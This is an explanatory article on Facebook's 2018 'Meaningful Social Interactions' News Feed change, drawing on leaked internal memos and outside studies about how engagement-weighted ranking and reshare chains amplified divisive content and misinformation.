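# Facebook's internal research on how its 2018 "Meaningful Social Interactions" change amplified divisive and angry content

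## The 2018 News Feed change and the leaked memos about it

Meaningful social interactions (MSI) was Facebook's name for a weighted count of comments, reshares, emoji reactions and similar actions. In January 2018 the company made a high count the main goal of its News Feed, the scrolling page of posts users see when they open the site or app. Over the next two years, Facebook's data scientists reported in memos that the change rewarded angry and divisive posts, especially in politics and news. The memos became public in autumn 2021, first through The Wall Street Journal and then through Frances Haugen, the former product manager who had copied them.

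Friends, groups and Pages (the public profiles of publishers, businesses and politicians) post far more than most people will scroll through, so Facebook has to choose what to show. It once showed posts in chronological order, but by 2018 it had long relied on ranking, an automated scoring that decides which posts a user sees and in what order. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the Journal's article on the change, Hagey and Horwitz report that nearly three billion users spent most of their Facebook time in the feed. Advertising on Facebook and Instagram supplied nearly all of the company's $86 billion revenue in 2020. The feed has since changed again. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) traces a long suppression of news and a rise in reactions to it after Facebook relented in 2025.

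### The announcement and its two motives

On 11 January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that the company would make sure time on the site was "time well spent". BGR's *Mark Zuckerberg just reminded us that Facebook is bad* (2018) quotes him as writing that posts from businesses, brands and media were "crowding out the personal moments" that connect people. Product managers' goal changed from helping people find relevant content to getting them to interact more with friends and family.

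The same day, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show them higher in the feed. It would also put posts from friends and family ahead of public content, so Pages would probably lose reach.

The preference for friends can conflict with the preference for discussion. Favouring friends puts people ahead of institutions, whereas favouring discussion promotes whatever gets people talking, and Mosseri's own examples included a news article or video with many comments. Pages that drew few comments or reactions could expect the largest losses, so any publisher who read the announcement could see the need to attract more of them. Mosseri promised that Facebook would continue to demote "engagement-bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting, but a post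 can start an argument without asking anyone to comment.

MSI used existing ranking signals for a new goal. Mosseri acknowledged that ranking already used comments, shares and reactions, and according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Facebook had counted an emoji reaction as five likes since 2017. A company spokeswoman later denied that MSI was a "sea change", but Hagey and Horwitz call it one of the biggest changes Facebook ever made to the feed.

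Zuckerberg gave well-being as the reason for the change. A month earlier, two Facebook researchers had set out the supporting evidence in *Hard Questions* (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017). *Facebook Admits Social Media Can Harm Your Mental Health* (Morris, 2017) summarised it as showing that passively consuming content could harm people's mood, while interacting with others, especially close friends, could improve it. Video was the main concern among passive uses. Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and predicted that time on Facebook and some measures of engagement (visible actions such as liking, commenting and sharing) would fall. Time on Facebook had already fallen before the News Feed change, so MSI did not cause that earlier drop. Facebook (2018) told investors that late in 2017 it had cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. The BBC's *Facebook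 users spending less time online* put the reduction at about 5%.

Inside the company, staff discussed a less public reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and "original broadcast" posts, such as a person's post about the death of their dog, had been declining for years. Facebook feared that people who stopped posting would eventually stop using the site. One data scientist recalled in 2020 that teams had studied the problem and "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they came to suspect video and other professional content. The change was supposed to reverse the decline. In an internal training video, an employee cited both motives, speaking of an "ethical duty" and then adding, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

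The motives were compatible only as long as the interactions Facebook counted were also good for people.

### The points and the ranking score

Facebook settled the weights in little more than a month. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business report on the leaked documents, describes a note of 21 December 2017 in which staff explained that they had considered both what users called meaningful and what would keep them posting. Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive, and learned that people cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. They also used experiments in which some posts had received a few extra likes or comments to predict how many more original posts people would write in response.

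The survey also did not support some of the point values. Many users cared little about having their posts reshared, since they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Yet a reshare with a few words attached earned as many points as a substantial comment.

In the Journal's version of the scale, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. The note defined significant as having at least five distinct "tokens" (roughly, words). Shares and messages also counted as significant if they had a photo or video. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* instead gives 15 points for an ordinary comment and 30 for one with a photo, video or link.

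| Action | Hagey and Horwitz | Metz | CBS News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 5, or 30 if significant | 15 | 15 |
| Ordinary comment | no figure | no figure | 15 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 | 30 | 30, with photo, video or link |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

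In an invented example without multipliers, a family photo draws 200 likes and 5 significant comments, which makes 200 × 1 + 5 × 30 = 350 points. A quarrelsome post draws 40 likes, 30 angry reactions and 20 significant comments, which makes 40 × 1 + 30 × 5 + 20 × 30 = 790. The quarrelsome post draws fewer than half as many actions as the photo (90 against 205) but scores more than twice as high, mostly because of the comments. Without the angry reactions, it would still have 640 points. If everyone quarrelling were a stranger to the poster, the 0.3 multiplier would reduce its score to 237, below the photo's if the photo kept its full points. The multipliers could therefore lower the scores of quarrels, though less for a fight within a group and perhaps not at all for a fight among friends.

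The points so far belong to a metric, a tally that Facebook made after people had acted, to judge whether the feed was meeting its goal. Ranking has to happen before anyone acts. Eckles (2021), in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, explains how platforms get from one to the other. Companies usually define their goals for each user or for the whole service, and they cannot try out every possible ordering of the posts on each user to see which serves the goal best. They therefore give every post its own score. A statistical model, trained on records of what people did with earlier posts, predicts how likely this viewer is to take each action, and the system adds up the predictions with a weight on each:

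score = weight of a like × probability of a like + weight of a reaction × probability of a reaction + weight of a comment × probability of a comment + …

Suppose Facebook had shown each of the two invented posts to 1,000 similar people, and the model predicts that the next viewer will behave as they did. The photo has a predicted probability of 0.2 for a like and 0.005 for a significant comment, so its score is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35. The quarrel has probabilities of 0.04 for a like, 0.03 for an angry reaction and 0.02 for a significant comment, so its score is 0.04 + 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.79. The quarrel ranks higher, although the viewer will most likely not interact with either post.

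The real system was more elaborate. Platforms commonly subtract points for predicted "negative" actions such as hiding a post, and Facebook also added "downstream MSI", a credit for the comments and shares it expected a post to receive later if people reshared it. It is also unclear whether the ranking used the same weights as the metric. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reconstructs the ranking formula from the leaked documents using the published point values, adjusted for closeness. But Eckles notes that companies often choose ranking weights by experiment, picking whichever set best raises the metric, so the two sets of weights may differ even if they push the ranking in the same direction.

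On either reading, the basic score did not account for why someone commented. According to CBS News's description of an internal report from December 2019, users who commented to express dissatisfaction did not know that Facebook counted the comment as meaningful engagement and would show them more of the same.

### The first results

The change served its business purpose fairly well. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, time spent on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. The fall in comments slowed, although the aim had been to reverse it.

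A research note of 6 November 2019, described by Metz, credits MSI with increases that year in likes and comments between users, daily users, revenue and time spent looking at News Feeds. The increase in time spent is hard to reconcile with the August tests. The results may differ because the tests measured time on the platform rather than in the feed, or because they covered one month rather than the whole year, but neither article resolves the conflict. It is therefore not clear that MSI reduced the time users spent on Facebook.

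The benefits were also uneven. By April 2018 Facebook had found that relying on MSI was reducing its daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it had chosen 11 countries where it would balance MSI with more video. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer made people open Facebook more often.

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly during the summer of 2018, and many said the quality of their feeds had gone down. The Journal's article gives no percentages. However, according to a memo mentioned in the article, content shared by close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and users found it more meaningful. The emphasis on close connections therefore seems to have worked as intended.

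Complaints of this kind are hard to interpret without a comparison group, because people may sour on a website for reasons unrelated to ranking. A company can create such a group with a holdout, keeping a small, randomly chosen set of users on the old version when it launches a change, sometimes for months. Because the users are chosen at random, a later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce must come from the change. One of the leaked memos is titled "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout". *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, an article by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin on the technology site Gizmodo, describes it and a companion document as accounts of an experiment that followed a mid-2018 adjustment of the MSI metric and examined users' overall response. The date and subject fit the summer surveys in the Journal's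 account, although neither article connects them. If the surveys did use a holdout, they are considerably stronger evidence than a report of unhappy users alone.

A finding that MSI ranking was worse than the ranking before it would not show that having no ranking is better. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) recounts a February 2018 test in which a Facebook researcher turned ranking off almost entirely for 0.05% of users. Their experience got worse, and Facebook made more money.

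### How the memos became public

Haugen had worked on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, one of the teams responsible for reducing misinformation and other harmful content. The Journal began its series on the documents in September 2021 without naming its source, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021) noted. Haugen also disclosed the documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and Haugen's lawyers gave Congress a redacted version, which a consortium of 17 American news organisations then obtained. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), a separate group of European outlets had the same set, and each member did its own reporting.

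Gizmodo began publishing the documents in April 2022. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, count more than 1,300 documents in the whole collection and list the batches Gizmodo released up to June 2023. Outside experts helped to review and redact the documents before their release. The released papers on MSI include parts two, four and five of a series on the metric, but Gizmodo withheld parts one and three as too sensitive. Since October 2023, researchers have also been able to search more than 800 of the documents, stored as about 20,000 images, in an archive at Harvard, according to GIJN.

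Outsiders therefore have only a selection, which one critical employee made and lawyers and editors then cut. They know many of the memos only through the sentences reporters quoted. Even newsrooms with access to the same leak disagreed on how many points an event reply was worth. The papers also vary in standing. Some report experiments on large numbers of users, while others are slide decks or discussion threads. In "Is Ranking Good?", a presentation from May 2018, for example, one employee argued that ranking had degraded friendship on Facebook, and colleagues disagreed in the comments. A quotation from "an internal document" could come from either kind of paper.

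### Three claims that need different evidence

People who cite the memos tend to say that Facebook "knew its algorithm spread anger". That sentence contains at least three claims.

The weakest claim is that bad content is prevalent in some class of posts, such as those that people reshare. Researchers can establish this just by counting bad posts in a fair sample. It could be true even if ranking had no effect, because people may pass on angry or false material regardless of the order in which they see it.

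The claim that ranking amplifies such posts is stronger. Eckles defines algorithmic amplification as greater reach than a post would have under some baseline algorithm, and points out that there is often no single obvious baseline. Evidence for amplification has to compare two ranking methods, preferably with users randomly assigned to them, and the result applies only to those two methods.

People care most about the claim that the extra reach changes what users post, feel or believe. Ranking can have such effects. Before the 2012 US presidential election, Facebook gave over a million randomly chosen Americans a feed with more hard news. Eckles cites a preliminary analysis which found that they knew more about politics, changed some policy preferences and voted at a higher rate. But people also adapt, sometimes in ways that undo the first effect. Eckles imagines a user whose relative constantly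 posts about politics from the other side. Ranking hides most of those posts. A chronological feed would show them all until the user got annoyed and unfollowed the relative, and the user would then see fewer opposing views than with ranking.

Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes another limit of experiments on individual users. These experiments assume that what happens to one user does not depend on how Facebook treats the others. Harm to something shared, such as an election, breaks that assumption because it also reaches the comparison group. Effects on the people who supply the posts break it too. When the head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook in 2018 that the new ranking rewarded divisive content, the complaint concerned pressure on the whole company's output. A publisher writes for everyone's feed, so a trial that alters the feed of one user in a hundred barely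 changes the publisher's incentives.

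## Publishers and political parties: the reports that outrage paid

Facebook's staff relied heavily on what publishers and political parties told them, because trials on individual users reveal little about how publishers and parties respond to ranking.

### BuzzFeed's complaint

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive content publishers made was going viral, giving them a reason to make more. Hagey and Horwitz report that he pointed to the BuzzFeed post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who attacked BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble finding an audience.

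Peretti blamed the new ranking and wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". His complaint went beyond political anger. In his email, he listed junk science, "extremely disturbing news" and gross images, as well as posts that exploited racial divisions.

BuzzFeed also had money at stake, because it had built its business on content that spread through social media. According to Comscore, a firm that measures web traffic, BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. ABC News lost 12%, the local forum site Topix 53%, and Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, 46%. Breitbart's loss does not necessarily contradict Peretti's claim that divisive posts did best, because Facebook had warned that publishers in general would lose reach, and a site's total traffic does not show how its individual posts performed.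 Peretti based his claim on BuzzFeed's own numbers and his observations of other publishers' posts.

A team of Facebook data scientists cited Peretti's complaint in a memo and warned that the company's approach was having "unhealthy side effects" on political posts and news. One of them later called this "an increasing liability". They could see data that Peretti could not, which gives their agreement some weight, but the sentences the Journal quoted contain no measurements.

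Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* provides some outside evidence about what spread, using figures that Meta, Facebook's parent company, supplied on 35 American news outlets from January 2017 to January 2019. When Facebook introduced MSI, articles from less reliable outlets gained engagement relative to those from more reliable ones. People also shared more divisive articles, although this result is less certain. Shaw had a language model rate a sample of headlines for divisiveness from 1 to 10, then trained a second model on those ratings to score the rest.

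Shaw attributes both shifts to the way MSI favoured close connections. Users whose posts mostly reach like-minded friends are less likely to be corrected publicly and can expect more approval. However, Facebook changed the rewards for comments and reshares at the same time, so it is hard to tell which part of the update was responsible. The results support Peretti's view of what spread, but they measure what users shared, not whether publishers changed what they wrote.

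Newspaper headlines offer a better test of whether publishers adapt. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) compares the print and online headlines of the same articles in eleven major American newspapers between 2017 and 2024. Print is a useful baseline because Facebook's ranking does not decide who sees it. On average, the online headlines were more partisan and more negative in tone. In July 2022 Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to reduce political content, and the slant of online headlines promptly moved closer to that of print. This is good evidence that ranking affects how partisan headlines are. The gap in tone did not change, so the study gives little support to the idea that ranking also makes headlines angrier.

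### What parties told Facebook's researchers

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported similar pressure on politicians. Their paper, which CBS News identifies as "Political Party Response to '18 Algorithm Change", followed a research trip to the European Union. They talked to parties about the change and did not measure what appeared in users' feeds. Polskie Radio's *Facebook fomented online 'social-civil war' in Poland* (2021), relaying NBC News, reports that the phrase "social-civil war" came from a researcher who based the assessment on conversations with Polish political operatives. The paper is therefore evidence of what party staff believed, or at least what they were willing to tell Facebook.

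The social media managers of one Polish party, which the researchers did not name, estimated that they had shifted from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. According to the researchers, the managers had done this "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". The researchers wrote that Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement. These parties claimed that they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Many parties, including some that had become more negative, said they worried about the long-term effects on democracy.

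Some European parties went further and told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the site. This would be more serious than a change of tone because it would alter the policies offered to voters. The published extracts do not identify the parties or the policies, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

Political parties in Central and Eastern Europe found it harder to reach their own supporters through their Facebook pages after the change, according to complaints they made to Nina Jankowicz, who studies social media and democracy in the region and spoke to the Journal. To get back into people's feeds, they needed posts that drew comments and shares, and provoking anger was often a way to get them. On this account, MSI's preference for friends and family took away the parties' ordinary reach, and its reward for discussion gave them a way to win some of it back.

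Parties with opposite interests agreed that the algorithm encouraged negative campaigning, which makes the claim more believable, since politicians who campaign negatively have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm. In a Washington Post article reprinted by Stars and Stripes, the mainstream parties complain of a "structural incentive to engage in attack politics" and link it to the outsize influence of radical parties. A Facebook employee quoted by Polskie Radio said that extremist parties in various countries celebrated how the new ranking rewarded their "provocation strategies" on subjects such as immigration. Tomasz Grabarczyk, who ran social media for Poland's far-right Confederation party, called it a "hate algorithm" but acknowledged that the party's emotional messages did well. Anna Sikora, who did the same job for the left-wing party Razem and had not met Facebook's team, said that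 Razem reached many people when it quoted something stupid an opponent had said. Razem had also tried short videos and posting in groups, with limited success.

Still, people who depend on Facebook can misread its effects. Brad Parscale, the digital strategist for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told the Journal that "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative and Trump videos, but he had noticed political videos doing worse as early as mid-2017, months before MSI.

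Facebook employees disagreed about how far the company should intervene. Some suggested giving less weight to angry reactions. Staff who argued for changes said these would benefit Facebook as well as the public, comparing outrage to fast food that users would eventually give up. In a later discussion of research on extreme parties, one employee was uncomfortable with treating some legal parties as less worthy of distribution because of their ideology. A colleague agreed that Facebook should not judge parties, but thought it should question which kinds of messages its ranking amplified. A rule about messages would not single out parties by name, but it would still disadvantage extreme parties more if they rely more on angry messages.

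### Checking the accounts against parties' posts

The Polish claims are the easiest to check, because the parties' official posts are public. The analytics firm Sotrender, whose co-founder Dominik Batorski had met Facebook's researchers in Warsaw, analysed major parties' posts for the Post. A mix of positive and negative posts had done well before 2018, but afterwards negative posts were more likely to get many shares. This fits the parties' complaint that negativity worked better than before.

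The behaviour of the two main parties does not resemble the sudden turn to 80% negative posts in Facebook's report. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, appeared to turn negative in 2015, when it lost elections, more than two years before MSI. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. The managers who gave the 80% estimate may have worked for another party or exaggerated.

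They may also have been describing posts that Batorski did not count. The analysis covered only official party pages, and much of the parties' online fighting took place elsewhere. Law and Justice's recent campaigns had attacked LGBT "ideology", for example, but not on the party's main account. The Polish data therefore give stronger support to the claim that negative posts earned more shares than to the claim that parties responded by posting more of them.

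Even the evidence on shares does not isolate the effect of ranking, because people might have grown angrier and shared more negative posts under any ranking. Shares also do not show how many people saw a post. Facebook raised that objection to another analysis, in which Confederation had the 14 most popular party posts of a single week. Confederation formed only in late 2018, so its success cannot be compared with its results under the old ranking.

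A study of American parties has a longer record and a comparison with another site. Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, examined over a thousand local parties. They used data from CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for tracking public posts, covering January 2016 to August 2021, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* (2022). After years in which the two sides had drawn similar numbers of interactions, Republican pages pulled ahead. In an interview with Miami University, Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, the researchers gave these totals:

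| Shares of local parties' posts | January–June 2018 | January–June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 222,297 | 800,659 |
| Republican | 150,862 | 1,684,586 |

Shares of Democratic posts grew by a factor of 3.6 and shares of Republican posts by a factor of 11, even though Democratic parties posted more often in the first half of 2019. The researchers dated the shift to late 2018 using a changepoint model, which looks for the point where the pattern in a series of numbers changes. Twitter had no comparable shift, so a general surge of enthusiasm for Republicans is a less likely explanation, although the two sites had different users.

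The timing only partly supports MSI as the cause. Facebook announced the change in January 2018, but Democratic posts still had more shares over the following six months. If MSI was responsible, either its effect took months to appear or a later adjustment produced it. Reuning and colleagues conclude only that a ranking effect "seems possible", and Reuning said nobody could establish the cause without access to the algorithm. The researchers also counted interactions of every kind, so their results do not show that the Republican posts were angrier.

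Meta called the finding "implausible", arguing that MSI had reduced public content such as parties' posts and that the trend coincided with a divisive election cycle. The first argument is weak, because Facebook could have shown fewer party posts overall while giving some parties a larger share of them. The election is a more plausible explanation, but the Republican lead was still large in the first half of 2019, after the November 2018 midterms, and an election alone does not explain why Twitter differed.

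### What followed pages published

Party pages supply only a small part of the politics on Facebook. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) cover much more of it in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*. They recruited 1,115 American users, who listed the pages and groups they followed. The researchers collected about 193 million posts published between 2012 and 2023 from a random tenth of those pages and groups. They used a language model to label the English and Spanish posts as political or not, after it had correctly labelled 97% of 500 test posts.

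To measure the effect of MSI, the researchers estimated what would have happened without it. They fitted a time-series model to data from before January 2018, accounting for the existing trend, weekly and yearly cycles, and measures such as overall activity. They then projected the model forward and compared the projection with what pages and groups actually published. The political share of posts was 15.5% higher than projected in the first year after MSI and 22.1% higher by the fourth.

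These are relative changes, not percentage points. If the model projected that 16% of posts would be political, a 15.5% increase would raise that share to about 18.5%.

The number of political posts hardly changed, with estimated effects below 1% in every period. The political share rose because pages and groups published fewer non-political posts than projected. In the invented example, the 16 political posts would remain, while the non-political ones would fall from 84 to about 71.

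Zaman and colleagues counted everything that the pages and groups published, whether or not Facebook's ranking showed it to anyone, and they name this as their study's most significant limitation. They still sometimes write as if they had measured the feed, and they suggest that MSI filtered non-political content out of it. Their result is about what was published, which may have changed because hobby and entertainment pages, for example, lost reach and posted less while political posting continued much as before.

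That differs from the response Peretti and the parties described. The number of political posts stayed flat, so there is no sign that pages reacted to MSI by publishing more about politics. They could still have made their political posts angrier, but the researchers did not measure tone. The result is also better evidence about publishers than about parties, since news pages supplied 43.7% of the political posts and explicitly political pages only 16.3%.

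The estimates are also accurate only if nothing else changed the trend after January 2018. The next four years included two national elections and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Facebook made other changes to the feed. Zaman and colleagues therefore present their results as evidence of the direction of the effect rather than its exact size.

### The company's reply

Facebook told the Journal that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions." Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Dani Lever, another spokesperson, told the Post that Facebook could not be the chief cause of polarization because polarization was not rising everywhere Facebook was popular. The company also told Fox Business that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative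 (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, 2021).

These are reasonable arguments against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of political division. Facebook's researchers had reported something narrower: parties and publishers saw a reward for attacks and sensationalism and changed their posts to get it. Even if a country's divisions are older than Facebook, its parties can attack each other more because attacks now spread further. Testing this would require comparing what parties posted, and how far it spread, before and after the ranking changed, rather than comparing countries by Facebook's popularity.

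Facebook's chief product officer, Chris Cox, and its vice president of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, had written an internal document called "What We Know About Polarization" to help employees rebut critics. According to BuzzFeed News, the newsroom of Peretti's company, the document cited a range of academic studies but no recent data from Facebook's own research teams.

Facebook later gained better evidence on polarization. Fortune (2023) describes experiments during the 2020 US election in which outside researchers, working with Meta, replaced some users' ranked feeds with a chronological list. This had no measurable effect on polarization, but the experiments, like other trials on individual users, left the incentives of publishers and parties almost unchanged.

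Surveys taken before and after the 2018 change can pick up effects that spread through the supply of posts. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) uses surveys from Italy and the United States and concludes that MSI contributed to more extreme political views and more hostility between supporters of rival parties. The American data identified Facebook users, but the Italian data recorded only whether people used the internet to form political opinions. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, which could also have affected those views. Because the surveys lack random assignment, they can't rule out other causes as well as the experiments can, but they come closer to testing a change that reached everyone at once.

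Facebook partly conceded the narrower claim about incentives. In August 2021 it expanded tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, told the Journal that the company felt the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

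## Reshare chains: what Facebook measured and which fixes it accepted

By the time Facebook expanded those tests on political posts in August 2021, some of its data scientists had wanted limits on resharing for more than two years. Resharing can spread a post far beyond its author's followers, and the data scientists had found that harmful posts were unusually common among reshares.

Reshare depth is the number of times a post has been passed on before it reaches a viewer. Suppose Ana posts a rumour and a friend, Ben, sees the original at depth zero. Ben reshares it and Cara sees it at depth one. Cara reshares it and Dev sees it at depth two. Dev knows Cara but probably not Ana, so Dev has little idea whether to trust Ana.

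Facebook's staff called a post like the one Dev sees a deep reshare. Some used the term for every reshare at depth two or more. According to Hagey and Horwitz, a data scientist who proposed a limit in 2019 used it for reshares seen by people who were neither friends nor followers of the original poster. By that definition, Cara would also be seeing a deep reshare, unless she was Ana's friend or follower.

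### How downstream MSI worked

Ranking affected every step of the chain, because Cara could pass on only what Facebook showed Cara. Besides the points it predicted from Cara, Facebook gave the post credit, through downstream MSI, for comments and shares it expected further along the chain. A simplified version of the calculation is:

score = points expected from this viewer + probability that this viewer reshares × points expected further along the chain

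With invented numbers, Facebook might score two posts for Cara like this:

| Post | Points expected from Cara | Probability that Cara reshares | Points expected further along | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.50 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Rumour | 0.40 | 0.05 | 20 | 1.40 |

Cara is likely to interact more with the recipe, but the rumour ranks first because of how her friends, and their friends, would interact with it.

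A Facebook employee objected to this in "We are Responsible for Viral Content", an internal post of 11 December 2019. Amnesty International (2022) quotes the post at length in *The Social Atrocity*, a report on Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar. The employee explained that ranking separately predicted what users would engage with and "what we think you may pass along". The employee argued that Facebook had introduced virality, unlike conversation between close friends, and that it occurred "because we intentionally encourage it for business reasons". The employee added that "we don't know" what happens when a company introduces virality in places where people already believe the worst about vulnerable ethnic groups.

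### What staff found among reshares

Facebook's researchers wrote in memos quoted by the Journal that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". This describes how common such posts were among reshares but does not establish whether ranking gave them more reach.

Kantrowitz (2021), in *The Case To Reform The Share Button, According To Facebook's Own Research*, reported on a leaked 2019 study that measured the pattern, and Social Media Today reprinted the main figures. People who saw a reshare of a reshare were four times as likely to be seeing misinformation as people who saw a typical photo or link. After a few more reshares, they were five to ten times as likely. In India, people who saw deep reshares were twenty times as likely.

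These ratios do not show how common misinformation was. If misinformation made up 10 in every 10,000 typical views (an invented figure), four times that rate would be 40 in 10,000, and twenty times would be 200, or 2%. A limit on deep reshares could therefore cut misinformation by a larger proportion than other content and still affect mostly harmless posts.

Researchers also found that deep reshares, those at depth two or more, accounted for 38% of all views of misinformation in link posts and 65% in photos, compared with about 20% of views of content from Pages. Pages are an imperfect comparison, since their followers see their posts directly and some Pages publish misinformation themselves. As a rough estimate, views in each category would have fallen by these percentages if Facebook had stopped showing deep reshares and nobody had changed their behaviour.

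The data scientists also concluded, according to Hagey and Horwitz, that the heavy weight on reshared material made angry voices louder. Facebook had some experimental evidence on this. In the December 2019 post, the employee wrote that recent experiments had removed the models predicting what users would reshare, and that this improved Facebook's measures of misinformation and hate. The passages Amnesty quotes don't give the size of the improvement. The experiments are still better evidence against downstream MSI than the depth study, because they measured what changed when Facebook removed the predictions.

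### The fixes Facebook accepted

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of deep reshares. The data scientist wrote that harmful content could go viral, "often before we can catch it and mitigate its effects". The proposal also cited complaints from publishers and political operatives that the emphasis on reshares pushed them towards negativity.

Facebook can limit reshare depth without having to decide which posts are harmful. Another employee explained why this mattered in "Demoting on Integrity Signals is not enough", a document colleagues were discussing in July 2019 and Amnesty also quotes. By the best estimates the employee had seen, Facebook acted against only about 2% of the hate speech on its platform. The employee wrote that it might never have a model that caught even a majority of harmful posts in sensitive areas.

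Yet the employee thought Facebook could reliably judge a ranking change with the same weak models. Suppose a model detects one in ten hateful posts. It will miss most of the posts Facebook would like to demote. But if it misses the same proportion under two versions of ranking, and finds 50 hateful posts under one and 40 under the other, Facebook can tell that the second shows people less hate and choose it.

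Facebook's main concession still depended on identifying posts by topic. Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for civic content (posts about politics and social issues) and health information helped reduce the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 the company made the change for both. In their guide to the leaked ranking documents, Cameron and colleagues list a launch note called "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health". The title suggests that Facebook replaced downstream MSI with another prediction, whereas the Journal describes a reduction. The guide also lists a "Max Reshare Depth Experiment", which reported results on how resharing counted towards MSI, so staff were examining the metric as well as the ranking.

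Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Mark Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change beyond civic and health posts and beyond the few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where it was already making changes. In an April 2020 memo about the meeting, she wrote, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but she reported, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

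These are Stepanov's words rather than Zuckerberg's, and "material" leaves room for a small loss. Still, the condition was hard to meet, because downstream MSI promoted posts likely to collect comments and reshares. Removing it would tend to lower MSI even if users were better off. A fall in MSI could be a real loss to users if MSI measured something they valued, but ranking also rewarded comments from people who hated a post, as the December 2019 post had pointed out.

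Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated memo, sets out a plan to test broader limits in countries at risk of violence. It mentions the civic and health change as an existing launch, so staff must have written it after that change. They wanted measures that Facebook could use in a crisis and proposed to compare three:

- a speed limit, which would slow posts that were moving quickly down a reshare chain
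- a demotion for all reshares at depth two or more
- the removal of downstream MSI from ranking for every kind of post

Each measure would apply to 1% of users for a month, with another 1% as a control group, in most of the countries that Facebook considered most at risk, excluding the United States. Staff planned to track inflammatory posts, misinformation, MSI and the number of sessions. They preferred measures that ignored what a post said, partly because these were easier to defend than judgements about individual posts. They also noted that Facebook's model for recognising civic content missed much of it in many at-risk countries, so the 2020 change would have worked least well in some of the places where Facebook most feared violence.

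The memo describes the design of an experiment and contains no results. According to the memo, all three measures had "proven effects" on misinformation, but an employee pointed out in the comments that the linked data on reshare depth and inflammatory posts covered only the United States. Someone replied that Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found that this reduced inflammatory content. They also mentioned some analysis for India and Indonesia and said the experiment would provide firmer data.

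Facebook accepted limits for certain topics and for countries in crisis, but the general limit remained a proposal. Its messaging service, WhatsApp, went further and restricted how often people could forward messages. The company reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages worldwide, according to Social Media Today. This fall shows that a simple limit can shorten chains, but not how many of the messages it stopped were false.

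### How misinformation spread in the 2020 election

Outside researchers later got access to much better data. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) worked with Meta to study about a billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. For the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares, they reconstructed the whole tree of who reshared from whom, without learning the users' identities. They counted a post as misinformation if Facebook's outside fact-checkers had rated it false or it matched a post they had rated false.

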